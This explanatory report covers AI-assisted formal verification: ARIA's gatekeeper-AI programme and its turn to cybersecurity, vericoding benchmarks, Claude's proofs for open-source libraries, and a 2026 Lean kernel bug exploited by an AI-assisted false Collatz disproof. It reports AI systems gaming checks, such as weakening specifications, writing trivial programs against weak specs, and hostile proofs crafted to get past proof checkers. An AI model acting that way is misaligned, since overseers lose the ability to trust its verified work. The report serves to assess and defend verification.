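The tooling teams would create languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. A power grid, for example, has switches that are either on or off, a frequency that varies continuously, exposure to random weather and perhaps a neural network controlling it. Engineers usually describe these with different kinds of mathematics, and ARIA wanted a common language that could combine them. Several teams drew on category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together. In early 2025, ARIA offered £14.2 million to software developers who would build a platform on this theory, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

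ARIA set aside £18 million for a single non-profit to develop the machine-learning capabilities the workflow needed. Companies and researchers would then use the resulting system, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page calls "gatekeeper AI", for tasks such as running energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for the first phase of applications. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

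The applications also had a political purpose. ARIA hoped that showing gatekeepers to be both safe and profitable would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through them.

### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine learning track shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Davidad explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every frontier model released in the previous year had been more capable than expected. Ordinary AI development would therefore probably soon supply many of the same skills as a dedicated team, making such a team much less valuable. Davidad had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject every applicant, and quickly agreed when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

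Later results support this judgement. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, a general-purpose AI, had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

In early 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of physical-world applications, though it let the existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* home page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. This considerably weakens the original case for gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper can check everything an AI does to the grid it runs but can't stop an attacker from using another copy of the same AI without a gatekeeper.

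Davidad then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, became director. ARIA's announcement is undated, but the change came between the November interview and the new thesis of May 2026, most likely early in 2026.

In the new thesis, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA moved the £18 million from machine learning to tooling. Vilkinsons (2026), HASH's chief executive, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally thought frontier models would need fine-tuning before anyone could use its mathematical tools, but no longer thinks so.

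Progress in AI has made proofs easier to produce, but it has also made it harder to confine powerful AI to gatekeepers. ARIA's response resembles Omohundro's advice to protect infrastructure first. This approach could prevent a great deal of damage, but it no longer offers a general way to control a powerful AI.

### Eight cybersecurity projects

ARIA argues for starting with software because an attacker on a network can only send bits to code. If defenders prove that the code meets its specification whatever bits arrive, the attacker has nothing to exploit. Davidad's favoured demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use.

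Formal verification used to be extremely slow. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), notes that the seL4 microkernel, the core of a high-security operating system, took about 27 person-years to verify. The microkernel has 9,300 lines of code, so each person verified, on average, fewer than one and a half lines per working day. ARIA wants to know how much AI can speed this up.

In the call, published in May 2026, ARIA asked for teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles. The teams spend six weeks building the software and proving that it meets its specification, then an independent red team spends a week trying to break it. In the final week, the builders study the attacks and choose their next target. ARIA includes the red team because a specification can be incomplete and the assumptions behind a proof can fail in practice. A week of failed attacks is ordinary testing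 evidence, so confidence in the specification still rests partly on tests.

ARIA offered £20 million and has since put £22 million into eight projects. Its summary of them mentions containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The summary doesn't name the projects or the proof assistants they use, so it doesn't show how much they rely on Lean. The first projects were due to start on 1 September, which would leave time for only one full cycle by early December. ARIA was still recruiting, with another deadline on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

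Even if every proof succeeds, the benefits are limited. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on phishing, other social engineering or compromised suppliers. In *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) argues that specifications never perfectly capture what people want, and that nobody can fully verify modern programs because they depend on systems run by other organisations that don't share their code. A firewall partly avoids the second problem because its owner can prove which traffic it blocks without seeing the code on the other side. However, the firewall can't detect whether a permitted instruction to shut down a pump is a mistake.

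Ammann also acknowledges in the thesis that the programme still depends on how aligned and reliable AI systems are. Since a kernel can't catch a bad specification, Ammann wants people to review the specifications and assumptions closely, with tools that show them edge cases and counterexamples.

### What this means for Lean

The thesis is fairly critical of existing proof assistants. Ammann writes that today's proof infrastructure was built for humans, whereas the programme needs fleets of AI agents to work in parallel on proofs perhaps thousands of times larger than any so far. In the planned replacement, agents would store programs and proofs as structured objects in a database instead of text files. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the database could reject changes that lacked a valid proof. Agents could add a fact without rechecking everything.

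This would help with problems like the one Buzzard faced when compiling an enormous Lean proof, and would make certificates such as the supermartingale for the grid easier to use. A Lean user can define a supermartingale and prove theorems about it, but checking one for a large neural network requires a huge amount of numerical work, which Lean's kernel was not built to do quickly.

This doesn't mean ARIA is abandoning Lean. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) cites the Lean FRO's zlib project as evidence that AI can now verify real software. The letter also suggests proof checkers as a target for the cybersecurity teams, which could directly benefit Lean. The new backend is meant to build on existing proof assistants, including their small trusted kernels. A new platform would start without Lean's libraries and trained AI provers.

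People will most likely keep using Lean for mathematics and ordinary software, and need other tools for physical systems controlled by neural networks. Any new checker would become part of the trusted base, so its builders would have to show it is at least as reliable as Lean's kernel. They could write the checker in Lean and prove it correct there.

### Atlas Computing

Atlas Computing, a small American non-profit, has focused on helping people write and review specifications. *Announcing Atlas Computing* dates its founding to October 2023 and reports nearly $1 million in early funding, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the technology company Protocol Labs. Its two staff at the time were Evan Miyazono, the chief executive, and Daniel Windham, the software lead. Miyazono had worked closely with davidad at Protocol Labs, including on an earlier version of the Safeguarded AI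 plan, but davidad was not an Atlas employee and Atlas had received no money from ARIA.

The two organisations planned for ARIA to fund basic research while Atlas built tools that people could use sooner. Government departments might adopt ARIA's more advanced tools more readily if they were already using simple specifications to check AI outputs. In *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) argued that too few specialists can do formal verification and that AI could soon make up for the shortage.

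One of Atlas's first projects was to use AI to extract specifications from old code or plain English, then write programs and proofs to match. Old code is useful because it often contains the only record of what a system does, but the AI may copy its bugs into the specification. If an old login system accepts an empty password, for example, the AI might write a specification that requires this, and a new program with the same flaw would then be proved correct.

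A good review tool would show people such consequences before they approved the specification. For the `clamp` function, it could show that a program that always returns `lo` would satisfy the theorem. People who can't read Lean can still judge an example like that.

Atlas also planned a competition to predict the toxicity of chemicals, to show that a list of measurable biological effects could serve as a specification language for biochemistry. Success would be a step towards the safety rules for molecules that Tegmark and Omohundro's plan lacks, although an accurate prediction of toxicity is much weaker than a proof that a molecule is safe.

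Atlas's main output cited by others is a 2025 report by Lin, Miyazono and Windham on a toolchain for using AI to specify, write and verify code. Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono* describes a further project, in which Miyazono and Windham will build an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating specifications. It is unclear whether they had finished the tool by late 2026, or whether the toxicity competition took place. So far, Atlas seems to have had more influence through its research agenda than through software. Ammann pointed to that agenda as a way to automate formal verification, and ARIA cited the toolchain report in its cybersecurity call.

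## Can AI write verified software today, and how far can the proofs be trusted?

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark's evidence that AI can write verified software came from tests of vericoding, in which an AI writes both a program and its proof. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification; 44% in Rust with a verification tool called Verus; and 27% in Lean.

### The vericoding tests

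The figures come from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification defines the value of such a list and requires that the output contain only 0s and 1s and that its value equal the sum of the inputs' values. A checker examines the AI's answer, and the AI sees any error messages before trying again. For most tasks, it had five attempts. The researchers also blocked ways of cheating, such as weakening the specification or leaving a gap in the proof with Lean's placeholder `sorry`.

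A task counted as solved if any of nine AI models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust and 17.9% in Lean. The 96% that Tegmark quoted for proving existing programs correct also combines several models. The best single model reached 89%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 68% the year before.

Dafny and Verus leave most of the reasoning to an automatic solver, so the AI mainly has to supply hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the AI has to choose the tactics itself. Verifying Rust with Verus is harder than verifying Dafny partly because Rust's integers have a fixed size, so the AI must also prove that no calculation overflows. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean's low score is mostly because the models' training had focused on mathematical theorems rather than programs. A quarter of the Lean tasks also relied on a new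 feature, and the models solved only 7.6% of those. Without them, the Lean score would have been about 33%. Dafny scored higher, but its users have to trust the solver, which is far larger than Lean's kernel.

The researchers also read a sample of the successful answers. In about 9% of them the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the successes, the AI had solved a different problem from the one the benchmark's designers intended.

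These scores are more than a year old, and progress since then looks uneven. Without extended reasoning, newer closed models from American companies did about as well as their predecessors on part of the Lean benchmark. Specialised provers have improved much faster. On PutnamBench, a set of university-level competition problems, Seed-Prover solved just over 50% in August 2025, and Logical Intelligence's Aleph has since solved 99.4%. But those are mathematics problems, and even the vericoding tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines of code. A newer test, Dalek Bench, is closer to real work. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), it requires an AI to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository.

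Length alone no longer prevents an AI from finishing a proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a 13-million-line proof in 11 days, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic published the largest demonstration so far on real software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's security researchers worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project.

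OSS-Fuzz runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs and report any that crash it. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to the part of the library being tested. The researchers converted these tests automatically into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Each specification requires that the program not crash on any input up to 64 MB, rather than just on the inputs the fuzz test tries. The number of possible inputs up to that size has more than 150 million digits.

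EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Memory-safety errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, matter most because attackers often use them to take over a computer.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a compiled program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. No person could review that much, so the result depends on a machine checking it. Rocq, not Lean, checked these proofs, which supports the view that AI-written verification doesn't depend on any particular proof assistant.

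The work also exposed bugs, because an attempt to prove that a program can't crash gets stuck at any case where it can. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Those fixes are useful even to someone who doubts the proofs.

The guarantee covers only the entry points that already had fuzz tests, and only inputs under 64 MB. It holds only if the researchers' models of the processor and of Linux are correct.

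The processor in the model is a RISC-V chip. Claude proved properties of the compiled instructions, so unlike the `clamp` proof, this one doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. But most computers have x86 or ARM chips, which run different compiled versions of the library. The proof doesn't strictly cover those versions, although most bugs in the source code would affect the RISC-V version too.

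"No crash" is also a weak specification, since a decompression library that turned every file into zeros would satisfy it. So the speed is hard to compare with the 27 person-years people spent on seL4, whose proof also covers what the software does. The choice was still sensible, because nobody had to write 123 specifications by hand and ruling out memory errors is valuable. In one case Claude proved a stronger property, that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format.

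### Bugs outside the proof

The Signal Shot challenge aims to verify the messaging app Signal in Lean. Tegmark said in November 2025 that work had begun and that Signal would become the first formally verified messaging app. He was describing a plan, so his statement isn't evidence of what AI can do with a program of that size.

The compression program lean-zip is better evidence, because someone has tried to break it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a fuzzing campaign against it. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the fuzzer found no memory errors in 105 million runs of the C code that Lean generated from the program, but it did find two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was a denial-of-service flaw, and the other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

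This is a good result for the proved part, but the second bug shows how much a proof depends on things outside it. The Ethereum Foundation lists these dependencies for a Lean proof about SP1, a virtual machine that runs RISC-V programs. Anyone relying on the proof has to trust the official description of RISC-V, the tool that translates it into Lean, another tool that translates SP1's rules from Rust, the theorem statements and any axioms. Someone running a compiled Lean program would have to trust the runtime as well.

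The gap can be wider when an AI writes the formal model. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, had Claude describe part of that product's software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bugs were real, but point out that a proof about Claude's model doesn't show that the code is correct, because the code might do something the model leaves out.

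### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false theorem. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed the kernel's checks. The conjecture, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

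A missing check on certain data types caused the bug, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users define a type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a tree might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the new type, the tree, appears inside another type, the list. The kernel handles a nested definition by generating a simpler auxiliary type and checking that. But some types have a phantom parameter, which their fields never mention. These parameters disappeared from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked them.

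An attacker could hide an expression there that treated a value of one type as if it belonged to another, and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the flaw to make Lean accept a proof that 0 = 1, and Lean reported that the proof depended on no axioms.

The bug was a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean files couldn't trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the parameters and would have caught the mistake. The attack needed a program that ran inside Lean and sent the definition straight to the kernel. So mathematicians checking their own work were at little risk, but anyone who built a stranger's project or imported a malicious library was exposed, and so was anyone checking the work of an untrusted AI.

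Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers prepared a fix within an hour. Every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 has the bug, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*. Brossard warned that anyone using Lean proofs to certify security products or aircraft software would have to recheck them with a corrected kernel.

This was one of several such bugs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe another that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in July, and the developers fixed more in August. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a flaw outside the kernel, which the security firm found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was in a function that cuts up strings, and it made Lean display blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof. Commenting on the Collatz bug,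 de Moura said that this was "going to keep happening."

### Do more checkers help?

The usual defence is to run the proof through a second checker that someone else wrote. Kumar's disproof also passed one of these, nanoda, because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda checked the parameter that the kernel didn't check, but when an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda didn't confirm that the record had the right type. The disproof contained such an expression in that parameter. Nanoda's developer had fixed the bug about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the bug report.

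Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the effort. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) criticizes systems like Lean for storing enormous proofs so that other programs can check them, and for building too many complicated features into the kernel. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

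I think the Collatz bug supports both sides. Getting past both checkers took two separate bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped this attack. But the checkers are less independent than they look, because they implement the same complicated rules. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because it had copied the kernel's handling of these types. The Lean FRO also reports that nanoda accepted a bogus proof that exploited one of the kernel bugs fixed in August. A second checker protects well against accidents, but a hostile AI can search for a proof that gets past both.

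Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs that might be dishonest. It works from an exported copy of the proof, so a malicious program in the original project can't interfere with the kernel. This blocked Hulin's bug but not the Collatz bug, which survived the export, according to the notes for the corrected version (Lean, 2026). The Lean Kernel Arena runs different kernels on the same test proofs, which is another way to find disagreements between them.

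In October, the developers began shipping Lean with four additional kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, in Lean under close supervision by Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so the kernel's checking algorithm can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so users don't have to give up speed.

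This check is circular because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A flaw in con-leche could survive if the official kernel had a bug that affected this proof. Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could also make con-leche misbehave, as the lean-zip overflow suggests. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The same compiler or runtime bug is unlikely to exist in both languages.

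De Moura has argued that one vendor shouldn't supply both the AI and the checker. Here Anthropic's Claude wrote a checker that people may use on Claude's own proofs. That is acceptable only because nobody has to trust Claude that the checker is correct, so the statement of the consistency theorem is one of the most important things for people to review.

### Does the theorem match what people wanted?

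Kevin Buzzard suggests four tests for AI-generated Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them as checking whether the Lean statement matches the one people care about, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. The axiom check matters because a file can declare its own conclusion as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

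The first test catches the most basic problem, which is Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 results with code and found that for about 38 of them, the code didn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw that the code compiled could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

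Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, applied the four tests to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them. The newest release of Lean could no longer compile two files, and it listed an extra axiom for eight theorems, although their meaning hadn't changed. Most seriously, 13 statements on the website were stronger than what the files proved. This is a small sample from one site, but it suggests that ordinary users should worry more about inaccurate descriptions of theorems than about errors in the kernel.

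A correct Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, with a faulty proof that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write that argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, where one estimate needs four extra derivatives in the paper but five in Lean. These mismatches don't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, but people who want to learn from the written proof still have to check it themselves.

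Some errors in a specification are easier to notice than others. Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is too strong, because it allows a, b and c to be 0, which makes it false. An AI asked to prove it would fail, and somebody would then look for the reason.

Suppose instead that the statement had correctly required a, b and c to be positive but covered only values of n divisible by 4. That version is true and follows from a result Fermat proved. The code would compile, use only the normal axioms and pass every kernel's checks. Only a person who read the statement would notice that almost all of the theorem was missing.

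This difference also affects how much a successful proof should reassure people. Buzzard writes that the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly is that its system proved it. That makes sense for a classification, because leaving a group off the list by mistake would make the theorem false. A safety specification usually lacks this protection, because forgetting to forbid something makes the proof easier.

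AI could supply the examples a review tool would need to reveal these omissions. When specifications in the vericoding tests were too weak, the models often wrote trivial programs that satisfied them.
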